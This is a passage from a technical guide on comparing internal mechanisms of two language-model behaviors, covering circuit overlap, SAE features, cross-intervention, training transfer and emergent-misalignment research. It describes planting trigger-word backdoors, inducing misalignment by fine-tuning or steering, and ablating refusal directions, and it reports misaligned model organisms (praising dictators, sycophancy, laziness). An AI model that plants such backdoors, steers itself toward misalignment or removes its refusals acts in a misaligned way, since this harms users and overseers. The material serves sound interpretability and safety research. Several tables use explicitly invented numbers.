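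Some of the low overlap between neuron circuits comes from their unequal sizes. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ARC Challenge circuit contained 200 neurons and the circuit for questions about colors contained 6,767. Even if the larger circuit had included every neuron in the smaller one, their Jaccard index would have been only 0.03. The ablation results support the same conclusion without using this index, although a larger circuit may also do more damage when ablated.

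Earlier studies often treated shared heads as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that in GPT-2 Medium the circuits for the name task and a task about colored objects shared 78% of their attention heads. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

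A component that is in one task's circuit but not another's is not necessarily specific to the first task. When Li and Subramani ablated only such components, performance on the other tasks usually fell at least as much as performance on the task itself. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its own components were ablated, while the other tasks lost 25%.

If the circuits of heads and MLP blocks for A and B have an index of 0.56, A and B may be no more closely related than addition and science questions. A neuron-level index of 0.05 would not show that they use separate mechanisms either, because circuits found from two halves of A's prompts might score almost as low. The researcher therefore needs a floor from unrelated behaviors and a ceiling from two halves of one behavior's prompts, measured for each size of part. Li and Subramani studied small models and ordinary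 tasks with short answers, so typical values for conditional behaviors could differ.

Li and Subramani found that SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like single neurons, rather than falling between neurons and whole blocks. On average, 17.3% of an example's features belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9.4% of its neurons. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and roughly a tenth of the size.

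The name task showed that features common to many prompts may have little to do with the answer. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's own highest-scoring features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani concluded that the recurring features represent the prompt template. They had scored features by comparing prompts that shared a template and differed only in the order of the names, so using matched prompts doesn't fully prevent template features from scoring highly. In the running example, A's and B's prompts all contain a short false claim, and features for that format could appear on both lists.

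### Overlap and transfer between circuits

Another way to compare two circuits is to test whether one can do the other's work. Rai and colleagues created 32 variants of four tasks, including the name task with two or three people, and addition with two or three numbers. They found a circuit for each variant and then ran it alone on another variant, replacing the activations outside the circuit with activations from a different prompt. They measured the result by faithfulness:

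f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for an incorrect one, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A circuit that performs as well as the full model has a faithfulness of 1. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit performed worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

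They tested 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Two circuits from separate halves of one variant's prompts had an index of 0.580, which serves as the ceiling. With the floor of 0.026, the adjustment from the section on baselines gives the last column below:

| Transfer between the two circuits | Pairs | Median Jaccard index | Adjusted for floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
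| In both directions | 43 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| In one direction | 86 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| In neither direction | 7 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Overlap barely separates the three outcomes. Pairs that transferred in one direction overlapped as much as pairs that transferred in both. The seven pairs that did not transfer in either direction had somewhat lower overlap indices, from 0.30 to 0.48, but these were still far above chance.

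A pair of circuits with a lower index can transfer better than a pair with a higher one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for adding two and three numbers had an index of only 0.36, yet the two circuits worked equally well on each kind of problem. Another task lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for questions about the fourth and eighth boxes had an index of 0.48 but failed to transfer in either direction. The shortfall in faithfulness was 30 percentage points in one direction and just above the noise threshold in the other.

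If one behavior's circuit also works for a second behavior, but not the reverse, the first circuit may contain the second's mechanism and more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for the name task with three people had a faithfulness of 0.98 on prompts with two people, while the two-person circuit had only 0.57 on prompts with three. Handling three names may require everything that handling two does, plus some extra steps. Alternatively, as Rai and colleagues note, the mechanisms may be different but partly overlap.

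A poor circuit can also make transfer look one-way. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts with three boxes had a faithfulness of only 0.41 on its own variant, while circuits from prompts with other numbers of boxes scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on the same prompts. Every circuit could therefore count as transferring to the three-box variant, because the score it had to match was so low. Researchers should check that both circuits work well on their own behaviors before interpreting a difference between the two directions of transfer.

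The circuits for A and B should not transfer completely, even if she identified both perfectly. A's circuit includes heads that detect "Velmora" but may lack heads that detect a statement of expertise, in which case it could not produce B by itself. To test only the later stages, she could keep B's edges in the early layers and use A's edges after that.

A single circuit found by searching on pooled prompts for A and B does not show that the two behaviors share a mechanism, because the circuit may combine two separate ones. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B, this mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were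 in both of these separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, and 55% were only in the boxes circuit.

The same problem can occur within B if the model treats doctors and engineers differently. Rai and colleagues tried to detect such mixtures by grouping prompts with similar attribution scores. The method mostly separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions. For the other pairs, circuits from these groups did not consistently differ more clearly than circuits from random groups.

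### What counts as the same SAE feature

SAE features are appealing units to compare because researchers can often describe what a feature responds to. "Both behaviors use the feature for agreeing with the user" sounds more informative than "both use head 12 in layer 20". But retraining the SAE could divide the same activations into different features, whereas heads and neurons are part of the model itself.

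The number of features two behaviors share can depend on the size of the dictionary, partly because of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. A small dictionary might contain one feature for agreeing with the user, which fires during both behavior A and behavior B. A larger one might instead contain a feature for agreeing after an unfamiliar word, which fires only during A, and another for agreeing with an expert, which fires only during B. A and B would then share a feature in the first dictionary and none in the second, even though the model is the same.

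Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature appears to represent some property but doesn't fire in certain cases because a narrower feature represents the property there instead. SAE training encourages this by rewarding reconstructions that use few active features. For example, the direction of a feature for medical claims by experts might include the agreement direction. The general agreement feature would then not fire on those prompts, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that B doesn't use agreement in the same way as A. The narrower feature's name might not indicate that it includes the agreement direction.

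In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that dictionaries trained on the same model and data learn different features when only the random seed changes, and Leask and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes also learn different features. A feature that two behaviors share in one dictionary may correspond to two features in another, or to none, so a claim that two behaviors use the same feature is incomplete without the name of the dictionary.

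Defenders of the method can reply that comparing two behaviors within one model does not require a unique dictionary, because the researcher can describe both behaviors with the same one. If a feature fires during both behaviors and ablating it weakens both, then both depend on something along the feature's direction, even if another dictionary does not contain that feature.

The reply works better for positive results than for negative ones. Splitting and absorption can give A and B separate features even when the two behaviors depend on the same underlying variable. She can check for this by comparing the directions of the features on the two lists as well as their identities, since features split from one parent may still point in similar directions. She can also repeat the comparison using dictionaries with different seeds and sizes. Indices of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.35 would suggest a fairly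 stable overlap, while 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40 would suggest that the index depends more on the dictionaries than on the behaviors.

Li and Subramani made a limited check of this kind by quadrupling the size of their dictionaries for three tasks. The share of features that recurred across examples stayed the same for two tasks and fell slightly for the third. This is somewhat reassuring about dictionary size, but they didn't report whether the overlap between tasks stayed the same, and they didn't vary the seed.

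A shared dictionary may also describe one behavior better than the other. If researchers trained it on ordinary text before planting A, it had no examples of "Velmora" and may have no feature for the marker. That part of the mechanism would be in the reconstruction error, which can be large. The dictionaries in Li and Subramani's study left 6% to 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. To test for this problem, the researcher can replace the activations with their reconstructions and check whether A and B still occur at their usual rates. If A disappears and B remains, a low overlap may only mean that the dictionary cannot represent A.

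## Testing whether an intervention on one behavior changes the other

Two behaviors can share many features or attention heads without depending on them in the same way. Cross-intervention tests this dependence directly. The researcher builds an intervention that removes or induces behavior A, applies it unchanged to behavior B, and compares the result with the effect of an intervention built for B.

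### Building and freezing the interventions

The simplest way to remove A is to ablate its direction. If u is A's difference-of-means vector, scaled to length one, and h is an activation, ablation replaces h with

h − (u · h)u,

which has no component along u. To induce A, the researcher adds the direction instead:

h + αu,

where α sets the strength. She could also intervene on SAE features, attention heads or circuit edges, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same.

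She should choose the layer and strength using only A's prompts. Raj, whose steering vectors appeared in the section on cosine similarity, for example, built each vector from one set of examples and chose the layer and strength using a second set. The search covered every layer first, then nine strengths at each of nine neighboring layers. The final strength had to keep losses on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit. Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new examples, with no further search if they failed. The average change in the probability of the target answer was 0.125 on the examples used to choose the settings and 0.124 on the new ones.

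Freezing the layer and strength matters even more when a researcher applies A's intervention to B. With 32 layers and nine strengths, a researcher who retuned A's direction on B's prompts would have 288 chances to find a setting that happened to change B.

The researcher must still choose layers where the test is fair. Ablating A's direction only at layer 8, for example, could remove A and leave B intact simply because B's signal does not reach the last token until layer 14. She should therefore search only later layers. She then builds B's intervention in the same way, using only B's prompts.

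### Transfer scores

For removal, the transfer score from A to B is

T(A→B) = (drop in B's rate from A's intervention) / (drop in B's rate from B's own intervention).

A score of 1 means A's intervention removes B as effectively as B's own intervention does. A score of 0 means A's intervention has no effect on B, and a negative score means it makes B more common.

B's rate in the running example was only 45%, which leaves little room for it to fall. Suppose the researcher keeps the claims for which a statement of expertise usually changes the model's answer, and new samples confirm a rate of 90% on them. A's rate is 96%. She ablates each direction in turn and gets these invented results:

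| Direction removed | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 90% |
| A's | 16% | 34% |
| B's | 84% | 20% |

A's intervention lowers A by 80 points, and B's intervention lowers B by 70 points. A's intervention also lowers B by 56 points, so T(A→B) = 56/70 = 0.80. B's intervention lowers A by 12 points, so T(B→A) = 12/80 = 0.15.

This asymmetry would make sense if A's direction mainly represented agreement in general and B's mainly represented trust in the user's knowledge. Removing A's direction would then stop both behaviors, but removing B's would leave A almost intact because A doesn't rely on that trust.

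The same scores could also arise because A is harder to remove. Fine-tuning may have created several routes from "Velmora" to agreement, so when the intervention on B's direction blocks one, the others still produce agreement. To check this, the researcher can repeat the test on a copy of the model in which she planted A more weakly.

The scale also affects the size of the asymmetry. A rate of 96% may barely move even when the model's preference for agreeing weakens considerably. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the drop from 96% to 84% is 1.52, and the drop from 96% to 16% is 4.84. T(B→A) is then 0.31 instead of 0.15, while T(A→B) stays at 0.80. The asymmetry shrinks but remains, so she should choose the scale in advance.

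The researcher also can't tell from the two scores which stage A and B share. To find out, she can also apply A's intervention to instructed agreement, the comparison behavior that a system prompt produces.

Induction uses the same formula with increases instead of drops, measured on prompts that don't normally trigger the behavior. Removal tests whether B depends on what A's direction carries, while induction tests whether adding that direction is enough to produce B. Induction adds little evidence in the running example because both behaviors consist of agreeing with false claims. Adding A's direction could make the model agree without using anything B normally uses. Induction would be more informative if B were a habit of answering experts in technical language. If adding A's direction made those answers more technical, a general push toward agreement would be unlikely to explain the change.

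A ratio is unreliable when its denominator is small. If B's own intervention lowered B by only 5 points, a cross effect of 4 points would also give a score of 0.80. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) therefore reports a ratio only when the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero. It also treats each prompt, rather than each generated answer, as the independent unit, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. The researcher should do the same, and report the four effects in percentage points beside the scores.

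### Controls

Any sufficiently damaging intervention will remove B, because a model that produces nonsense does not agree with false claims. The researcher therefore needs to know how much B falls under interventions that have nothing to do with A. Her results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Direction removed | Drop in B's rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B's own | 70 points | 1.00 |
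| A's | 56 points | 0.80 |
| Random | 1 point | 0.01 |
| Random, matched for general disruption | 7 points | 0.10 |
| A's, with shuffled labels | 10 points | 0.14 |
| Direction for giving Canadians temperatures in Celsius | 9 points | 0.13 |

The usual first control for steering is to add random directions of equal norm, which tests whether any vector of that size would have the same effect. Random directions are a weak control for ablation, because ablation ignores the vector's length. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions also carries on average only about 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A better control is to remove directions along which the activations are about as large as they are along A's direction.

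Matching for general disruption is stricter. Raj measured disruption on 48 prompts for unrelated behaviors, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after steering:

D = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)),

where p(t) is the original probability of token t and q(t) is its probability under steering. Raj adjusted the strength of each random direction until its divergence was within 10% of the real vector's, which succeeded in 94.7% of attempts. The real vector's effect on its own behavior exceeded the 97.5th percentile of these controls in 92 of 109 settings. In this study, shuffled labels were an even harder control, so a researcher should use both.

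An unrelated third behavior can serve as a control. Intervening on its direction should have little effect on B, as in the last row of the table, and intervening on A's direction should have little effect on the third behavior. If ablating A's direction also stopped the model from giving Canadians temperatures in Celsius, the score of 0.80 would be weak evidence of a special connection between A and B.

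These controls set a floor of about 0.14 for B. If the strictest control lowers A by 10 points, the floor for A is 10/80, or about 0.13, so B's effect on A is barely distinguishable from general damage. The ceiling may be lower than 1. The researcher can measure it by building a second intervention for B from different wordings and testing how well it removes B on the original prompts.

Capability checks should include benchmarks that were not used to choose the intervention's strength. Raj limited the drop on three benchmarks to three percentage points, but the interventions still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by an average of 10.24 points. The GSM8K test used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 settings. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose by an average of 6.63%.

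Nadaf follows a common protocol in which a judge model rates each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and counts it as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. This prevents gibberish from counting as evidence that an intervention induced misalignment. But when testing whether an intervention removes misalignment, the same rule can make a broken model look as if it is no longer misaligned, because incoherent answers don't count as misaligned. The researcher should therefore report the share of incoherent answers separately.

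Transfer on multiple-choice questions may not extend to free-text answers. When Raj moved from two-option questions to free-text answers, steering for and against sycophancy still worked in the expected directions. But steering for hallucination and steering against it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

### Double dissociation

A double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology, is the opposite of transfer in both directions. Suppose one patient loses grammar but can still do arithmetic. Grammar and arithmetic might depend on different parts of the brain, or grammar might be more vulnerable to damage. A second patient who loses arithmetic but keeps grammar makes the latter explanation much less likely. In a model, the equivalent finding is that the intervention on each behavior removes that behavior and spares the other. The running example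 isn't a double dissociation, because A's intervention removes most of B.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) looked for such a pattern in five language models. They used EAP-IG, the attribution method from the previous section, to find circuits for ten tasks, including calculation, subject–verb agreement and naming a word's category. In the main experiments, each circuit contained the highest-scoring 2.5% of the model's edges.

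Like Rai and colleagues, they ran each circuit alone on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness. They then divided this score by the faithfulness of the task's own circuit. This tests whether a circuit is enough to perform a task, so it is closer to induction than to removal.

In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for calculations written in digits transferred almost completely to the same calculations written in words, with a score of 0.93. The circuit for calculations in words scored 1.02 on those in digits. The digit circuit scored −0.01 on subject–verb agreement, so it was useless for that task. These results fit the conclusion that circuits depend more on the ability a task requires than on the form of its input.

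The separation was less clear when a grammar circuit was tested on arithmetic. The circuit for subject–verb agreement had an unadjusted score of 0.24 on calculation, compared with 0.60 for calculation's own circuit, so its transfer score was 0.40. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had a lower transfer score on subject–verb agreement, 0.19, although both of those tasks are linguistic.

Part of the 0.40 may be a baseline that other circuits would also reach. The other three language circuits had unadjusted scores between 0.20 and 0.29 on calculation, so the circuit for subject–verb agreement was not unusual. All four might share something with arithmetic, or almost any circuit of this size might recover that much. Testing random circuits of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. Kisako and colleagues call the two domains "largely dissociated" and do not claim a double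 dissociation, which fits these numbers.

Two behaviors can share part of their mechanism and still show a perfect double dissociation. Suppose A and B have separate detecting stages but share the stage that produces agreement. Ablating the detector for "Velmora" would remove only A, and ablating the detector for expertise would remove only B. This pattern shows that each behavior depends on a component the other doesn't need.

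### A misalignment direction that transfers between models

The most prominent positive result comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it after fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied copies of Qwen2.5-14B that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on different kinds of harmful advice. They extracted a difference-of-means direction for misalignment from one copy. Ablating it in other copies reduced misalignment, even in those trained on different data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted from different copies were also similar, with cosines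 mostly above 0.8.

Two directions can be causally connected even when their cosine is low, as a comparison recounted by Nadaf illustrates. Soligo and colleagues had also produced misalignment with a minimal adapter, a very small set of trainable weights added to the model. The direction the adapter learned had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. That is above the 0.014 or so typical of random directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream, but the two directions are still almost at right angles. A plausible explanation is that later layers convert the adapter's output into the misalignment direction. Comparing the two vectors directly would miss this conversion, but intervening on the later activations could reveal it.

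*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a similar connection in GPT-4o, using an SAE feature instead of a difference of means. It reports that steering toward a "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and that steering away from the same feature suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on bad data.

Nadaf's study provides further evidence for induction, using a direction that does not come from a misaligned model. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations defined a small subspace. Adding it to the model without any fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers as the strength increased, up to 45.4%. A random vector of the same norm had no such effect. Nadaf also held this subspace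 out during fine-tuning, but that tests training rather than a finished model.

Li and colleagues dispute that all emergent misalignment shares one direction. They argue that the datasets behind the convergence result were too similar, because they all consisted of people asking for advice. In their experiments with Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had an average cosine of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, rewriting the medical advice as computer code without changing its content gave a direction whose average cosine with the original was only 0.46.

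Low cosines alone are weak evidence of separate mechanisms, but Li and colleagues also tested ablation. When they ablated the insecure-code Olmo model's direction in the Olmo model trained on medical advice, misalignment increased significantly, giving a negative transfer score. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced misalignment.

This is good evidence against a universal misalignment direction, although it comes from one pair of datasets in one model. The result might also depend on how well the insecure-code direction was estimated. Li and colleagues found that changing the format of training data between advice and code lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average, so differently formatted datasets can produce behaviors of different strength. If insecure code made Olmo only weakly misaligned, its direction would be harder to estimate. However, a noisy direction explains a score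 near zero more easily than it explains a significant increase in misalignment.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports low cosine similarities between misalignment directions from different domains, at every layer. Its steering experiments used a separate layer and strength for each model and domain. This is reasonable for showing that each direction works on its own domain, but it doesn't test whether the same intervention, with its layer and strength unchanged, works on another domain.

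Soligo and colleagues later found that narrow and broad misalignment have distinct linear representations. A model trained on bad medical advice can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or become misaligned in general. Li and colleagues summarize this later work as arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce. Two models can learn from the same data and give equally bad medical advice through different representations, so the common direction might not remove the narrow behavior even though it works in broadly misaligned models.

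All these experiments compared separate copies of a model, usually with the same kind of misaligned output. They show that different training can lead to a similar causal direction. They didn't test the related question of whether two behaviors in one model share a mechanism.

### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

If the directions for A and B are orthogonal, ablating one doesn't change the activation's component along the other at that layer. But the next layer computes nonlinear functions of the whole activation, so the ablation can change that component in later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) showed this with two orthogonal directions that both controlled whether a model refused harmful requests. Ablating either one reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

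They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Let x be the model's normal activation at some layer, and let x₋ₐ and x₋ᵦ be the activations at the same layer when the model runs with direction a or b ablated. The two directions are representationally independent if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, a) = cos(x₋ᵦ, a) and cos(x, b) = cos(x₋ₐ, b).

Removing either direction must leave the other as strongly represented as before. The researcher has to allow a small tolerance because measured values never match exactly.

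The definition can help explain a transfer score. If ablating A's direction lowers B's rate by 56 points, the researcher can track B's direction through the same run. If B's direction weakens from layer 18 onward, A's direction probably contributes to something that layers 15 to 18 use to build B's direction. If B's direction stays unchanged while the behavior disappears, the intervention is more likely to act on a separate route to the output. The measure only covers the directions the researcher chose, so B could still change along others.

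### Effects through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also change a behavior through a pathway that the behavior does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The third unit alone produces the output. The first varies with x but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 in normal operation but would change the output if something activated it.

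Now take the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. To patch along v from an input x′ into an input x, one replaces only the component of the activation along v. The result is

h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

so the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The patch appears to have found where the network stores its input, although v doesn't include the third unit at all. The difference between the inputs along the disconnected unit has activated the dormant one.

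Ablation can mislead in the same way. Removing v from the original activation leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is −x + x = 0. The third unit still carries the signal, but the dormant unit now cancels it, so the signal seems to have disappeared.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, using the name task from the previous section. They studied an MLP layer that contributes little to this task and used an optimization method to find one direction in its hidden activations. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (An effect above 100% means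 that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.)

MLP layers are especially prone to the problem because many of their hidden directions have no effect on the output. In GPT-2 Small, this is true of at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions. Makelov and colleagues argue that interventions on the residual stream are less prone to it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations that seem correct can also meet it. They attributed the examples partly to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. In their original paper, Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for the small network. Rotating its hidden units makes v the direction that carries the signal and makes one of the other directions disconnected and the other dormant, so the labels depend on the choice of coordinates. But they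 argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components stores the same variable.

The dispute matters for cross-intervention when a researcher wants to claim that B normally uses A's direction. A difference-of-means vector contains only changes that A's trigger causes, so nothing in it is dormant for A. But part of it could be dormant for B, so ablating A's direction might stop B by disturbing a pathway that B never uses. To check, the researcher can split A's direction into the part that B's trigger also changes and the remainder, then ablate each separately. If ablating the first part alone has little effect on B, the evidence that the two behaviors share a mechanism is much weaker.

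### A shared late bottleneck

All behaviors of a language model pass through its last layers, so even a fairly selective intervention there can affect both behaviors in almost any pair. If A's direction near the end of the network mainly raises the probability of "Yes" and "That's right", removing it will weaken any behavior that begins with those words, regardless of how earlier layers produced that behavior.

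To look for such a bottleneck, the researcher can rebuild the interventions at several depths, confine each to one layer, and compare B with instructed agreement. With invented scores, the result might be:

| Layer (of 32) | From A to B | From A to instructed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 31 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At layer 31, A's intervention removes any kind of agreement, so the high score there is not evidence of a specific link between A and B. The gap at layer 20 is better evidence, because A's intervention there affects B much more than it affects instructed agreement.

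In Raj's experiments, where the behaviors differed more, steering toward one behavior changed the others most at about 42% of the network's depth on average, and much less at the later depths tested. This doesn't look like a bottleneck that strengthens steadily toward the output. But Raj didn't test the last quarter of the network, where a bottleneck is most likely.

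## Testing whether training on one behavior changes the other

Cross-intervention changes a model's activations during a run but not its weights. A researcher can also train the model on behavior A, which does change the weights, and then measure whether behavior B changes too. People call this result behavioral transfer, but they also use that name for a test without training, which checks whether the same changes of wording, context or persona switch both behaviors on and off. The two tests can disagree, so it helps to call the first the training test and the second the prompt test.

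### The training test

To train A out of the model in the running example, the researcher collects false claims that follow "Velmora", pairs each with an answer that corrects it, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. None of the training prompts may contain a statement of expertise, or she would be training on B directly. She then measures B on claims she held back. To train A in, she starts with a model that has only B, plants A, and checks whether B becomes stronger or weaker.

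B could also weaken simply because further training can erode what a model learned earlier. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy studied a version of Qwen3-32B whose training had reduced self-interested misbehavior in test scenarios. When they fine-tuned it further on its own answers to generic instructions, its score on a set of science questions recovered, but the trained behavior eroded.

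The researcher therefore needs a benign fine-tune of equal length. She trains a second copy of the model for the same number of steps, at the same learning rate, on the same claims and corrections without "Velmora". Her results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Further training | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 90% |
| Benign | 92% | 80% |
| Against A | 4% | 48% |
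| Against B | 70% | 10% |

Training against A lowers B by 42 points, but benign training alone lowers it by 10. Using the benign copy as the baseline, the transfer score from A to B is (80 − 48)/(80 − 10) = 0.46, compared with 0.53 without the control. From B to A it is (92 − 70)/(92 − 4) = 0.25. The numbers in each row should be averages over several training runs with different seeds.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* comes closest to this procedure. Its eight backdoors change the language, sentiment or letter case of the output, or make the model write a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the passages contained the backdoor's trigger followed by the ordinary continuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing the letter-case backdoors. Removing the backdoor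 that writes "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact. A control run on text without triggers weakened none of the eight, so general forgetting from further training doesn't explain the transfer.

Some of the transfer was one-sided. Removing the two fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the other backdoors, but the fixed-sentence backdoors survived nearly every attempt to remove other kinds.

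All eight triggers consist of three uncommon words inserted into ordinary text, so the model may have learned to ignore such words in general. The transfer would then come from how the model detects triggers, and the outputs might have nothing in common. That habit alone wouldn't explain why the fixed-sentence backdoors survived, although those backdoors may just be harder to remove. A and B are a better pair in this respect because a meaningless marker and a statement of expertise share few surface features.

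A variant of the test measures how quickly a model learns. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares five model organisms with matched controls. Each organism shows a behavior such as sycophancy or laziness only in narrow scenarios. When the researchers fine-tuned 5% of the parameters, every organism learned to show its behavior across a broad range of scenarios faster than its control did. In the running example, if a model with A learned to defer to experts faster than a model without A, B could be building on something the model had already learned with A.

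### The prompt test

The prompt test leaves the weights alone. It adapts the definition by Lubana and colleagues, under which two models are similar if the same changes to the input leave them unaffected. The researcher lists changes that make sense for both sets of prompts and don't touch either trigger. For each change, she measures how far it moves the gap between a behavior's rate with and without its trigger, and then she correlates the results for A and B across all the changes. She does the same for instructed agreement and for an unrelated habit. With invented numbers, in percentage points:

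| Change to the user's message | A | B | Instructed agreement | Celsius for Canadians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate it into Spanish | −6 | −10 | −4 | −2 |
| Add "Check every claim first" | −40 | −50 | −35 | 0 |
| Ask for a strict examiner's reply | −30 | −44 | −38 | −4 |
| Ask for a cheerful friend's reply | +2 | +6 | +1 | +1 |
| Ask for a one-word answer | −4 | −8 | −2 | −30 |
| Put it inside a Python string | −20 | −6 | −8 | −10 |

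A correlates with B at 0.92 and with the Celsius habit at −0.29. But A also correlates with instructed agreement at 0.93, so A and B seem to move together because both are forms of agreement. The Python string affects A more than B, perhaps because it hides the marker. Six changes are too few for a firm conclusion, so she would want dozens, preferably measured in log-odds.

If the researcher repeats the prompt test after training against A, she should also repeat it on the benign copy. Otherwise she can't tell whether removing A changed how B responds or whether any training would have.

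*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* combines both tests. The researchers fine-tuned small multilingual models on harmful English text and then asked questions in eight languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight, and was stronger in languages whose internal representations overlapped more with a shared misalignment direction. Activation similarity tracked transfer in this case, but a pattern across eight languages can't show that the overlap caused the transfer.

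### A persona subspace and training across domains

Nadaf used training to test whether misalignment in different domains shares a mechanism. Nadaf applied the previous section's contrast between a reckless and a cautious speaker to four unrelated domains, including code and sports, which gave a four-dimensional persona subspace of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for each. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.00078 (4/5,120).

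The random level is an easy baseline to beat. When Nadaf built subspaces from a contrast in writing style, they overlapped across domains even more than the persona subspaces did, at 0.801. So a high overlap isn't specific to misalignment, and style could have explained the persona result. To check this, Nadaf compared the core shared by the persona subspaces with the core shared by the style subspaces. The two cores overlapped at only 0.182, so most of the persona core lies outside the style core.

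Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. In ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the subspace reduced this to 0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. This control is somewhat lenient because the random subspace was not matched for how much of the activations it carries.

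The intervention also stopped the model from learning the behavior in the training data. Its score for giving bad advice in the trained domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had required in advance that it fall by no more than 5 points. Both results depend on the same judge's alignment scores, so anything that makes all answers look more aligned will lower both. Nadaf concedes that the projection may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, rather than a mechanism specific to misalignment.

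Nadaf also trained on one domain and tested on another, measuring a margin defined as the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, averaged over questions. Training on bad financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51 nats (units of natural logarithm), and training on bad medical advice raised the margin on financial questions by 11 nats. Only these two domains had enough test questions for the comparison.

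A related experiment shows why a margin needs a benign control. Nadaf trained a model on bad data from four domains and, separately, on the same amount of benign data. The bad data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats, but the benign data raised it by 115.2. The difference was much clearer in written answers, of which 26.9% were misaligned after training on bad data and 1.0% after training on benign data. These results come from a single model, trained with small adapters. In that model, fine-tuning on insecure code did not produce more misaligned answers than fine-tuning on the same code with an educational purpose, which is the contrast that originally defined emergent misalignment.

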